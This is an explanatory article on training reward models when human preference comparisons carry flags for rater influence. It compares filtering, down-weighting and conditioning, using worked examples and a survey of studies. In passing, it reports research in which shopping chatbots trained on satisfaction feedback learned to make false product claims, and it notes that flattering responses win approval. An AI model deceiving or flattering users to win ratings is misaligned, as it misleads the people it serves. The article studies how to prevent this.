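# Filtering, Down-weighting or Conditioning on Influence Flags When Training Reward Models

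## What an influence flag is and why a reward model needs one

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's responses, giving higher scores to those people would like better. Developers use the scores to train chatbots and other AI systems, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model learns to score responses by predicting people's picks in comparisons, where a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks one.

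The person choosing between responses is not always in a good state to judge. They may be drunk, ill, under pressure from an employer, or charmed by a response that flatters them. An influence flag marks a comparison in which the person was, or may have been, influenced when choosing. A developer whose dataset has these flags must decide what to do with the flagged comparisons, and that decision affects what the reward model learns.

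### From comparisons to scores

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes RLHF in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on curated prompts and responses. They then collect comparisons and train a reward model on them. Finally, they train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers now also train on synthetic data generated from written specifications of good behaviour, but human feedback is still central, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026).

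The second stage rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance of choosing A, a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), an early application, people compared video clips under two seconds long. The paper likens the scores to the Elo ratings of chess players.

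Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the reward model by minimising the total loss, to which each comparison contributes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen response 2 points below, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the order the person picked.

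Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level.

Ordinary training gives every comparison equal weight. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers handle such data, quotes the team that built a well-known 2022 dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, which treated its comparisons as "binary and of equal weight". But the team left out comparisons in which the worker had only the faintest preference. Developers have therefore already selected comparisons by a property of the judgment, though not by influence.

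In the third stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to where it started. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, training ideally ends with the probability of each response proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/λ), where r is its score and λ is the strength of the penalty. An error in the score gap between two responses therefore becomes an error in how often the AI system gives one rather than the other.

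### Where the flags come from

The simplest source of influence flags is self-report, where annotators answer a question in the annotation tool about whether they feel pressured, unwell or intoxicated. These answers are easy to collect, but they depend on people noticing the influence and admitting to it, and flattery often works on people who do not notice it.

Session metadata can supply an influence flag without anyone having to ask annotators about their state. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who write about annotators under lasting strain, propose several proxies: session length, the gaps between judgments, and the share of distressing prompts an annotator has recently seen. The datasets they discuss often include timestamps, but annotator identifiers are less reliably available, and direct measures of a person's state are usually missing. A flag built from these proxies marks conditions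 in which influence is more likely, but doesn't establish that influence occurred.

A third kind of flag comes from later regret. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on feedback given at the end of a conversation, with a large language model playing the customer. During training, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell, until it was negative on average. One chatbot falsely claimed that televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed. When the simulated customers saw the outcome of the purchase before giving feedback, satisfaction and real value rose together. Liang and colleagues replaced the earlier feedback with the later feedback. A developer who had both could also flag the comparisons where the two differ.

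Finally, a classifier can read the conversation and estimate whether influence was present. Sharma and colleagues ran language models over 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The models rated each conversation on a four-level scale, from "none" to "severe", for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard for a flag, because it counts "mild" as agreeing with "moderate", and a developer may want to draw the line between those two. An earlier screening step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so some never reached the main classifier.

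The same work gives a reason to think such flags matter for training. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values, often with expressions of regret, received a thumbs-up less often than average. A flag based on regret would catch many conversations in this last group but miss most users who still believe what they were told.

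These ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different response, so the ratings do not establish that influence caused the approval. The tilt may also be weaker in a reward model than in the ratings. When Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's standard reward models to pick the best of up to 32 responses to prompts written to invite this kind of behaviour, the rate of that behaviour changed little.

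### The sober preference and three ways to reach it

The aim is to learn the sober preference, meaning what the person would choose without the influence. Nobody observes this preference when a comparison has been influenced. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the general problem, which statisticians call the fundamental challenge of causal inference. We can observe what a person did in the circumstances that occurred, but never what the same person would have done in others.

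Taking the sober preference as the target is also a value judgment. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob naturally wants never to see conspiracy content, but once influenced he always wants to see it. Each state has its own reward function, no single behaviour is best under both, and someone has to choose which one the system should serve. The choice looks easy for Bob, but Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematics can also describe influence that seems welcome, as when good teaching changes a person's taste in books. An influence flag is useful only where people agree that the influence should not count.

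Three options then present themselves:

- Filtering removes the flagged comparisons before training.
- Down-weighting keeps them but makes them count for less, most simply by multiplying the loss of each by a number below 1, its loss weight.
- Conditioning gives the flag to the reward model as an input during training, then fixes that input at "not influenced" whenever the model scores a response.

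*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a second form of down-weighting. It gives each comparison a reliability weight, which is the assumed probability that the recorded choice matches the true preference. A reliability weight of one half makes the comparison uninformative, and a lower one makes it count as evidence for the response the person rejected, something a loss weight between 0 and 1 cannot do.

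### A worked example

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 comparisons in which someone shows an AI system their own work. In each, response A is candid about the work's faults and response B is flattering. Sober people choose A 80% of the time, and influenced people choose it 30% of the time. Influenced people made 300 of the comparisons. The numbers are invented, and they make the influence both common and strong so that its effect is easy to follow.

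The flag marks 60% of influenced comparisons (its recall) and mistakenly marks 10% of sober ones (its false-flag rate).

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenced | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Sober | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

More than a quarter of the flagged comparisons are sober, and 120 influenced comparisons sit unmarked among the rest.

Now train a reward model in the ordinary way, ignoring the flag. Sober people choose A in 560 comparisons and influenced people in 90, which makes 650 choices for A and 350 for B. Write d for the score gap r(A) − r(B). The total loss is

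−650 log σ(d) − 350 log(1 − σ(d)),

and it is smallest where σ(d) = 0.65. The reward model therefore learns that people choose A 65% of the time. The matching score gap is log(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. Sober people's choices alone would have given log(0.80/0.20), or 1.39. Candour still scores higher than flattery, but by less than half the proper margin.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive that if a fraction f of the comparisons comes from people in a shifted state, and the shift changes their probability of choosing A by δ, the probability in the reward model's training data is the sober probability plus f × δ. Here that is 0.80 + 0.3 × (−0.50) = 0.65. Their own examples are milder. If a fifth of comparisons shift by 15 percentage points, an even preference moves from 50% to 53%, and the score gap from 0 to 0.12. Nobody has measured the size of such shifts in RLHF data.

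Collecting more comparisons does not help, because ten thousand with the same mixture would still give 65%, only with a smaller margin of error. The margin may also shrink less than expected if annotators share working conditions. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's calculations, 1,000 annotators in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

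The usual check, which tests the reward model on comparisons held back from training, also fails. If those comparisons come from the same mixture of people, a model that predicts 65% will look perfectly calibrated. Developers can't detect the influence from the choices alone, because sober people who cared less about candour would have produced the same 650 and 350. They also need information about the circumstances of each choice, which the flag provides, though it is sometimes wrong.

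### What researchers have tested

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested filtering, down-weighting and conditioning against each other on comparisons flagged for influence. Most available experiments concern general label noise (recorded choices that are wrong for any reason) or context variables other than influence.

The closest three-way comparison comes from robotics. In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained three vision-language-action models on 5,000 human demonstrations of uneven quality. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers scored the demonstrations by how much progress they made towards the goal, and used the scores to weight the loss, to keep only the better half of the data, or to add a quality tag from 1 to 5 to the instruction. At test time, they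 set the tag to 5.

No single configuration was best for all three models. With one scoring method, tagging whole demonstrations beat plain training on every model, by 1%, 8% and 74% in relative terms, but the 74% gain was on a model that started with a success rate of only 5%. On another model, filtering beat tagging in all four matched settings. When Yan and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, tagging beat plain training in six of nine runs, tied in one and lost in two. These robot results also may not carry over to reward models, because a clumsy demonstration still moves, on the whole, towards the right goal, whereas an influenced choice in the worked example usually points to the wrong response.

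An earlier paper, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), also compares filtering, reward-based weighting and control tokens (a form of conditioning), applied to a language model's pretraining documents.

Research on the comparisons themselves mostly treats errors as reversed preferences. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, favours removing unreliable comparisons over reversing them. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns weights by assuming that each true preference has some chance of being recorded backwards. *Users as Annotators* (2025) comes closer to flagging the person, since it filters data by how attentive users seem, which it infers from how often they prefer the stronger of two AI models. But attentive users can still be influenced. A careless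 user chooses more or less at random, while a flattered user may read closely and consistently favour response B.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models with a context variable as an input, but the variable was whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. They also did not compare conditioning with filtering or down-weighting. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) uses mood and fatigue as variables, which are closer to influence flags, but it simulates the annotators and uses their state to decide who gets the next item.

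Two works directly address doubtful human judgments in RLHF, but neither tests whether handling them differently improves a reward model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for an audit. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that leaving out the more inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts in one dataset, so the handling of doubtful judgments can change the labels considerably. They describe both filtering and weighting as remedies, and call it "an open empirical question" whether either improves a reward model. They also note that the most widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items and metadata needed to check, which partly explains the gap in the literature.

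## The case for dropping flagged comparisons

Filtering is the simplest of the three ways to use an influence flag. In the worked example, a perfect flag would mark all 300 influenced comparisons and nothing else. Deleting them would leave 700 sober comparisons, in which people chose the candid response A 560 times, so the reward model would learn the sober preference of 80%. The example's actual flag makes mistakes, and deleting the 250 comparisons it marks leaves 630 sober and 120 influenced ones. People chose A in 504 of the sober comparisons and 36 of the influenced ones, which is 72% of the 750 that remain. The score gap between candour and flattery rises from 0.62 to 0.94. The correct gap is 1.39, so even this mediocre flag removes a little under half of the error.

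The developer could delete the flagged comparisons without knowing how influence works. The same deletion would have helped if influence had pushed people towards A, or had affected only some of them. By contrast, down-weighting requires choosing how much a flagged comparison should count, and conditioning requires the reward model to learn how influenced choices differ from sober ones, which is hard where the two rarely overlap.

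Filtering is also easy to audit. The deleted comparisons form a list that anyone can read, and a developer who doubts the flag can train a second reward model with those comparisons put back and see which scores change.

Finally, the reward model cannot learn anything from a deleted comparison. A conditioned model still learns what influenced people prefer, and depends on its flag input to keep that knowledge out of the scores. Filtering does not protect against the 120 influenced comparisons that the flag missed. Its protection is also limited to a fixed dataset, because an AI system that keeps training on its users' feedback may learn forms of influence that the flag does not catch.

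### Setting aside suspect choices

Welfare economists have developed an argument for this kind of deletion. They traditionally judge what is good for a person by what the person chooses, which fails when someone picks x over y in one setting and y over x in another. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes each choice by the available options and an "ancillary condition", a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but should not affect an outsider's view of what is best for the person. Examples are how the options are presented, which option is the default, or an irrelevant number the person has just seen.

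Under their rule, x is better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. A writer might usually pick candid feedback but pick flattering feedback after a chatbot has praised them. If both choices count, they conflict, and the rule ranks neither kind of feedback above the other.

Leaving out some of a person's choices can settle how options rank. Bernheim and Rangel observe that this can never undo a ranking and may add new ones. Because someone could use this to remove whichever choices they dislike, Bernheim and Rangel ask for a reason that does not depend on the choice itself. Their main reason is that the person misunderstood the options, perhaps by overlooking some of them, forgetting a relevant fact, or wrongly predicting the consequences.

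In one of their examples, a man chooses x when he hears both options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If we learned that the room was dark, or that an eye doctor had certified him blind, we would trust the choice of x without needing a theory of his preferences. They apply the same reasoning to addiction, arguing that cues associated with a drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, so choices made in the presence of those cues should not guide policy, but choices made in advance, away from the cues, still can.

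One could try to correct a suspect choice instead of deleting it. Bernheim and Rangel say in a footnote that if we knew what the person believed the options were, we could reinterpret the choice as one between those imagined options. They suspect this is usually beyond what economics, neuroscience and psychology can do.

*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) gives a more general reason to avoid modelling what lies behind a choice. It describes someone who splits a prize equally with a partner only to avoid feeling guilty. This person might be happier if somebody else imposed an unequal split, but no choice of theirs could reveal this, because choosing to have the split imposed would bring the guilt back. Many accounts of a person's wellbeing can therefore fit the same choices. A model that corrects for influence must likewise assume something about how influence works, and it may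 be impossible to test that assumption from the choices alone.

This argument applies well to influence flags when the influence is deception. The simulated customers who believed a false claim about a television's resolution had misunderstood their options in this sense. The argument applies less well to social pressure, since an employee who gives the answer the boss wants may understand both responses. Bernheim and Rangel leave room for such cases, because they mention removing situations that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker", and impairments that stop people from doing what they want.

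However, they would keep some choices made in unusual states. They treat hunger as part of what makes an option good or bad, since food is worth more to a hungry person. They suggest asking whether the condition would still matter if somebody else made the choice. An annotator's headache would not matter, because the eventual user doesn't have it. But if a user with a migraine asks for help and prefers the shorter response, the migraine is a good reason for the preference, and dropping the comparison because of an illness flag would be a mistake.

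A developer also can't settle the matter by asking people which of their own choices to trust, because their answer is another choice made in a particular state, and Bernheim and Rangel see no reason to give it special authority. They advise labeling doubtful situations "provisionally suspect" and checking how much the conclusions change when those situations are left out. For a reward model, this means training with and without the flagged comparisons.

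### How much dropping doubtful judgments changes the labels

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how removing doubtful judgments changes a dataset's labels. They used PRISM, in which people rate AI responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rate how harmful prompts are. Both datasets use a 100-point scale.

They first looked for pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 36% of 673 pairs were inconsistent. In PRISM, the share depended heavily on which pairs were counted. It was 20% of 683 pairs in the main analysis and 55% of about 44,000 in a robustness check. In one PluriHarms pair, both prompts asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and the same person rated the first 100 for harm and the second 0.

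Ghafouri and colleagues then took 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had rated exactly the same response inconsistently, and sorted them into four types, each with its own recommended handling.

| Type of response | Example | Cases | Handling advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real preference | An ordinary reply to "Hello" received 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or down-weight |
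| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the way of asking; interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the rating reflects a fault in the task or a careless reading | A response that only repeated the prompt received 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
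| Genuine preference, though perhaps not yet settled | A response agreeing with a political statement received 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it, with methods that allow for differing values |

The researchers sorted the cases by their own reading of the content and included only inconsistent ratings, so the counts do not show how common each type is in the whole dataset.

Ghafouri and colleagues directly advise leaving out an annotator's answer only when it is a non-attitude. An answer from an annotator too drunk to read the responses is of this type. A flattered user's answer is closer to a constructed preference, because the user has a view that the flattery helped to form. For constructed preferences, Ghafouri and colleagues would rather improve the question than delete the answer. But they also warn against training on variation that follows features the model should not learn, such as surface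 wording, and flattery is arguably such a feature. The four types therefore support filtering much more clearly for some kinds of influence than for others.

To measure the effect of leaving people out, they gave each PluriHarms annotator an inconsistency ratio. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For every theme in which a person had rated at least five prompts, they computed

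inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings.

A ratio near 1 means that knowing a prompt's theme doesn't help predict how the person will rate it, while a ratio well below 1 means that the person gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. The ratio is an indirect measure of reliability. Someone who carefully separates mild from severe prompts within a theme will have a higher ratio than someone who rates them all the same.

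The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. If both halves gave about equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by half as much, or between 6 and 7 points. The paper's abstract mistakenly describes the full 13.19 points as the shift in mean ratings that filtering causes.

Their other main result, that the majority verdict reversed on 18.6% of prompts, comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the dividing line. According to an appendix, drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators flipped the verdict on 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. So a good part of the change may come from prompts near the dividing line,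 which could flip under almost any change of annotators.

These results show that the labels depend on which annotators are left out, but not that leaving some out makes the labels better. Ghafouri and colleagues had no independent record of which prompts were harmful, and the stricter annotators may have been too strict. Consistency does not guarantee validity either. As they point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check while measuring the wrong thing. An annotator who is flattered in every session would also pass.

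A better test would be to repeat some flagged comparisons when the same annotators are sober and count how many answers change. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that conflicts with the person's choices in other situations. Repeating comparisons need not be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that 500 repeated ratings at $0.50 each would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

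Their results also support flagging individual comparisons rather than blacklisting people. Age, education, politics and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, and the ratio varied more between themes than between people.

### Reward models trained on filtered data

In several experiments, researchers trained reward models after dropping comparisons they suspected were noise. They had no influence flags, so they used the recorded choices to guess which comparisons were bad.

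Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, tracked how well a reward model fitted each comparison during training. The loss was low and steady for most comparisons, but stayed high or fluctuated for others. They then trained a reward model on only the half of the data that was easiest to fit. A language model trained with this reward model outperformed one whose reward model was trained on all the data.

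Their full method, Collaborative Reward Modeling, trains two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model selects the comparisons whose recorded choices best match its own scores, and the other model trains on those. This keeps a model from reinforcing its own errors. The method also orders the data from easy to hard. To test it, Zhang and colleagues randomly reversed some of the choices in the training data and measured accuracy on several test sets.

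| Choices reversed | Ordinary training | Collaborative Reward Modeling |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| 20% | 67.8% | 74.2% |
| 40% | 63.4% | 68.2% |

These are good results for random errors. Influence is harder to deal with because it pushes many people in the same direction, so a reward model can learn it as easily as a real preference. In the worked example, the unfiltered reward model gives A a 65% chance of being chosen, so it rates every choice of B as less likely than every choice of A. Suppose a developer set a filter of this kind to treat 30% of the data as bad, and the filter had no other way to tell the comparisons apart. It would delete 300 of the 350 choices of B, including many by sober people. A would then win 93% of the remaining comparisons, which is almost as far from the correct 80% as the original 65%. If influenced people had made more than 60% of the comparisons,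 most of the recorded choices would have been of B, and the filter would have deleted choices of A instead.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tested more directly whether a comparison does harm. An influence function estimates how one training example changes a model's loss on a separate validation set. ("Influence" here refers to this effect, not to the annotator's state.) They trained a small reward model on about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries, scored each one against 100 validation comparisons, and retrained without the worst-scoring tenth. Accuracy rose by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on a test set of 1,000.

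The method defines harm relative to the validation set. If influenced people also made the validation choices, the method will preserve the influence. A developer could instead validate on as few as a hundred comparisons collected under sober conditions, then check whether the flagged comparisons are the harmful ones.

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) report the largest gains from filtering, but their work also provides the best reason to be careful about those gains. They treated the answer with more votes on an internet forum as the preferred one. They then scored both answers in each pair with an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model, dropped every pair where the model's ranking differed from the votes, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the rest.

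On data from Quora, a general question-and-answer site, filtering raised accuracy on all five benchmarks, in one case from 69.0% to 85.4%, and raised the average from 62.8% to 72.2%. On data from StackExchange, a more strictly moderated site, the average rose only from 71.7% to 72.5%, and one benchmark fell slightly. Wang and colleagues think StackExchange's quality control had already done most of the filtering. Adding a second large reward model as a filter, on two million pairs, brought little further improvement.

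Wang and colleagues then trained models on only the pairs that the filter had rejected. These models consistently got most benchmark questions wrong. One was right only 15.8% of the time on a benchmark where guessing would give 50%, so reversing its answers would give 84.2% accuracy. The researchers conclude that filtering passes the filter's own standards on to the model, and that developers should treat apparent contradictions in the votes as real human preferences.

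Only the first conclusion follows from the experiment. Even if every vote had been random, the rejected pairs would still be exactly those in which the vote went against the large reward model, and a model trained on them would still learn the reverse of the large model's judgments. For the same reason, some of the gains for Quora may come from copying a much larger reward model rather than from removing bad votes.

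An influence flag can avoid this problem if it depends only on the circumstances of the choice, such as session length or a report that the person was drunk. Flags based on regret are riskier, because people tend to regret one choice more than the other. Suppose all 250 flagged comparisons in the worked example were choices of B that people later regretted. Dropping them would leave 650 choices of A and 100 of B, so A would make up 87% of the remaining choices and the reward model would overvalue candour.

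### What dropping data costs

Deleting comparisons removes useful evidence as well as errors. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may discard valid signal, and think it works best when the problems are confined to identifiable people or items. Even with a perfect flag, filtering can do more harm than good if the influence is weak and data is scarce.

Suppose influence moves the chance of choosing A only from 80% to 75%, and again affects 30% of comparisons. Someone who keeps all n comparisons will on average find that people choose A 78.5% of the time. This is a bias of 1.5 percentage points, and more data will not remove it. Someone who filters has no bias but only 0.7n comparisons, so chance matters more. Mean squared error, the average squared distance from the right answer, adds the two kinds of error together:

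- keeping everything: 0.015² + (0.785 × 0.215) / n
- filtering: (0.80 × 0.20) / (0.7n)

The two are equally accurate at n ≈ 266. Below that, keeping everything is more accurate. The next table gives the root mean squared error, which is roughly the size of a typical error.

| Comparisons | Keeping everything | Filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 points | 4.8 points |
| 266 | 2.9 points | 2.9 points |
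| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 10,000 | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |

The break-even point depends mostly on how strong the influence is. If influence shifts choices by only one point, filtering helps only above about 7,400 comparisons. With the original shift from 80% to 30%, it helps at practically any size. An imperfect flag raises the break-even point somewhat, to about 316 comparisons for the five-point shift with the worked example's error rates.

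Preference datasets often hold tens of thousands of comparisons, but n counts only those that bear on the same score gap, such as the gap between candid and flattering replies to people who show their own work. A large dataset may contain few of these, so its size alone doesn't justify filtering. Annotators who share working conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent annotators would, which raises the break-even point further.

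Dropping flagged comparisons loses the most information when they cluster on one topic. Suppose 200 of a dataset's 10,000 comparisons are about bereavement, and a perfect flag marks 190 of them because the people making them were distressed. Deleting those 190 removes 1.9% of the dataset but 95% of its bereavement comparisons. If the reward model had to rely on the remaining ten, its typical error on that topic would be about 13 percentage points. Keeping all 200 would give an error of about 6 points if distress lowers the share choosing a given response from 80% to 75%, but 48 points if it lowers that share to 30%.

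In practice a reward model also learns from other topics, and this can help a great deal. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics forum did about as well on general benchmarks as one trained on the whole site. But those benchmarks mostly test whether answers are correct and relevant, qualities that have much in common across topics. Good scores on them are little evidence that a reward model trained on almost no conversations about grief can tell comfort from flattery.

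A developer can sometimes fill the gap by asking calm people to judge the deleted comparisons again. For people whose choices are nearly all suspect, such as those with dementia, Bernheim and Rangel similarly propose using the choices of people who are alike in other respects but have sound judgment. They warn that an unaffected person's choices are a poor substitute when a condition changes both how someone decides and how things feel to them, as an anxiety attack does. The warning also applies to bereavement. In such cases, the developer would have to work out what a clear-headed person would choose if they felt the same way, which requires the kind of model that filtering was supposed to avoid.

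## The case for down-weighting flagged comparisons

Filtering treats every flag as correct, so in the worked example it discards 70 sober comparisons along with the 180 influenced ones. Down-weighting keeps all 250 but gives them less weight in training. The case for doing so is that flags are uncertain and even a doubtful comparison contains information.

In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. For each comparison, they averaged the models' score gaps between the chosen and rejected responses. The average was negative for about a quarter of the comparisons, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher. A new reward model trained only on the fifth of comparisons with the lowest averages did worse than chance on held-out comparisons.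 With its labels reversed, that fifth worked about as well as ordinary data. Training on the next fifth, where the gaps were near zero, gave an accuracy of about 50%.

As with the pairs that the *WorldPM* filter rejected, part of this result follows from the sorting itself. But the researchers also asked GPT-4 to judge held-out comparisons. It agreed with the recorded choice 95.6% of the time in the group with the largest positive gaps, 54.4% in the group nearest zero, and 16.4% in the group with the most negative gaps. If GPT-4 is a fair judge, comparisons with gaps near zero should get no weight, and those with the most negative gaps should have their labels reversed.

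### Loss weights

A loss weight of 1 keeps a comparison in full and a loss weight of 0 filters it out. The best value often lies in between. Consider again the weak influence that moves the chance of choosing A from 80% to 75% in 30% of comparisons, and suppose the flag is perfect. If unflagged comparisons have a weight of 1, the weight v on flagged ones that minimises the mean squared error is

v = p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q) + kδ²),

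where p and q are the shares of sober and influenced people who choose A, δ is the difference between them, and k is the number of influenced comparisons.

| Comparisons | Best loss weight | Typical error with it | Keeping everything | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61 | 4.3 points | 4.4 points | 4.8 points |
| 266 | 0.41 | 2.7 points | 2.9 points | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 1.5 points | 2.0 points | 1.5 points |
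| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.5 points | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |

The gains over the better of the two simple options are small, and the best weight shrinks towards zero as data accumulates and only the bias remains. The developer also needs to know how strong the influence is. If a developer with 266 comparisons chose a weight of 0.41, but the influence actually moved people from 80% to 30%, the bias would be 7.5 points.

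With an imperfect flag, it seems natural to weight each comparison by the probability that the person was sober. In the worked example that is 630/750 = 0.84 for unflagged comparisons and 70/250 = 0.28 for flagged ones. People chose A in 540 of the unflagged comparisons and 110 of the flagged ones, so the reward model learns

(0.84 × 540 + 0.28 × 110) / (0.84 × 750 + 0.28 × 250) = 484.4 / 700 = 69.2%.

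This is better than the 65% from ordinary training but worse than the 72% from filtering. A loss weight scales down choices of A and choices of B by the same factor, so A's share of the flagged group stays at 44% whatever the weight. The result is a weighted average of 72% and 44%, so any positive weight on the flagged group pulls it below 72%. The weight of 0.84 doesn't help either, because it shrinks the 120 unmarked influenced comparisons and the 630 sober ones equally.

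A general formula for this comes from research on direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to RLHF with similar or better results. DPO replaces the reward model's score with

β × log(probability of the response under the model being trained / its probability under the starting model),

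where β sets the scale. The rest of the loss is the same as for a reward model, so a developer can move a correction from one to the other. Experiments with DPO usually judge the language model's responses, however, and good responses do not guarantee accurate scores.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* derives the score gap that a weighted loss produces for a given pair of responses. If a share q of the recorded choices are for A, and choices of A and B have average weights g⁺ and g⁻, the gap is

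log(q / (1 − q)) + log(g⁺ / g⁻).

If both weights are equal, the second term is zero. So if every comparison on a topic is flagged, as nearly all the bereavement comparisons were in the earlier example, giving them all the same low loss weight leaves the best-fitting gap on that topic unchanged. It only lets other topics matter more where the reward model generalises from them. To move the worked example from 65% to 80%, a choice of A would have to count 2.15 times as much as a choice of B. Setting that ratio requires knowing which response the influence favours.

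The same researchers also trained a small neural network to set the weights. Its inputs are the sum and the difference of the two responses' scores. They adjusted it so that the language model ranks two responses the same way after machine-translating the prompt into Chinese and back. In tests with randomly reversed labels, the network could distinguish reversed comparisons from correct ones, but less well as reversals became more common. On a summarisation dataset with 20% of labels reversed, the average weight was 0.72 for correct labels and 0.33 for reversed ones. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data with 40% reversed, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50.

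Consistency under translation is a poor test for influence, because a model that has learned to score flattery highly will do so however the prompt is worded. The researchers also tried a version that adjusts the network using a small set of clean comparisons, which did about as well in several settings. That version suits influence flags better, as long as the clean comparisons come from sober people.

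In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested learned weights on reward models themselves, using ratings of single responses instead of comparisons. Their method, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, which matches two distributions so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. Here it matches recorded ratings to the reward model's predictions, and the difference grows if the two responses differ in meaning or if the two numbers differ. SelectiveRM matches only a fixed fraction of the data, so the ratings that conflict most with those of similar responses drop out of the loss.

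After Pan and colleagues reversed some training labels, SelectiveRM had a lower mean squared error than ordinary training on all three datasets tested. On one safety dataset, the error fell from 0.089 to 0.057. The best fraction to match was roughly one minus the share of wrong labels. That share is hard to guess, because their estimates for five public datasets range from 1.4% to 47.8%.

They acknowledge that the method relies on correct labels being more consistent than wrong ones, and may fail when errors are systematic. Flattery will probably cause systematic errors, since it pushes many people in the same direction.

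### Reliability weights

A reliability weight also runs from 0 to 1, but it does something else. Let s be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that the true preference points the way the person chose is σ(s). *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* adds a second step, in which the record matches the true preference with probability w and shows its opposite with probability 1 − w. The probability of the recorded choice is then

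w σ(s) + (1 − w)(1 − σ(s)).

Now define the agreement m = 2σ(s) − 1. It runs from −1, when the model is sure the record is wrong, to 1, when it is sure the record is right. Substituting σ(s) = (1 + m)/2 gives

w(1 + m)/2 + (1 − w)(1 − m)/2 = 1/2 + (w − 1/2)m.

When w = 1, this is the ordinary probability σ(s). When w = 1/2, the second term is zero, so the probability is one half regardless of the scores and the comparison has no effect on training. When w is below 1/2, the recorded choice becomes more probable as the chosen response's score falls relative to the rejected one's, so training raises the score of the response that the person rejected.

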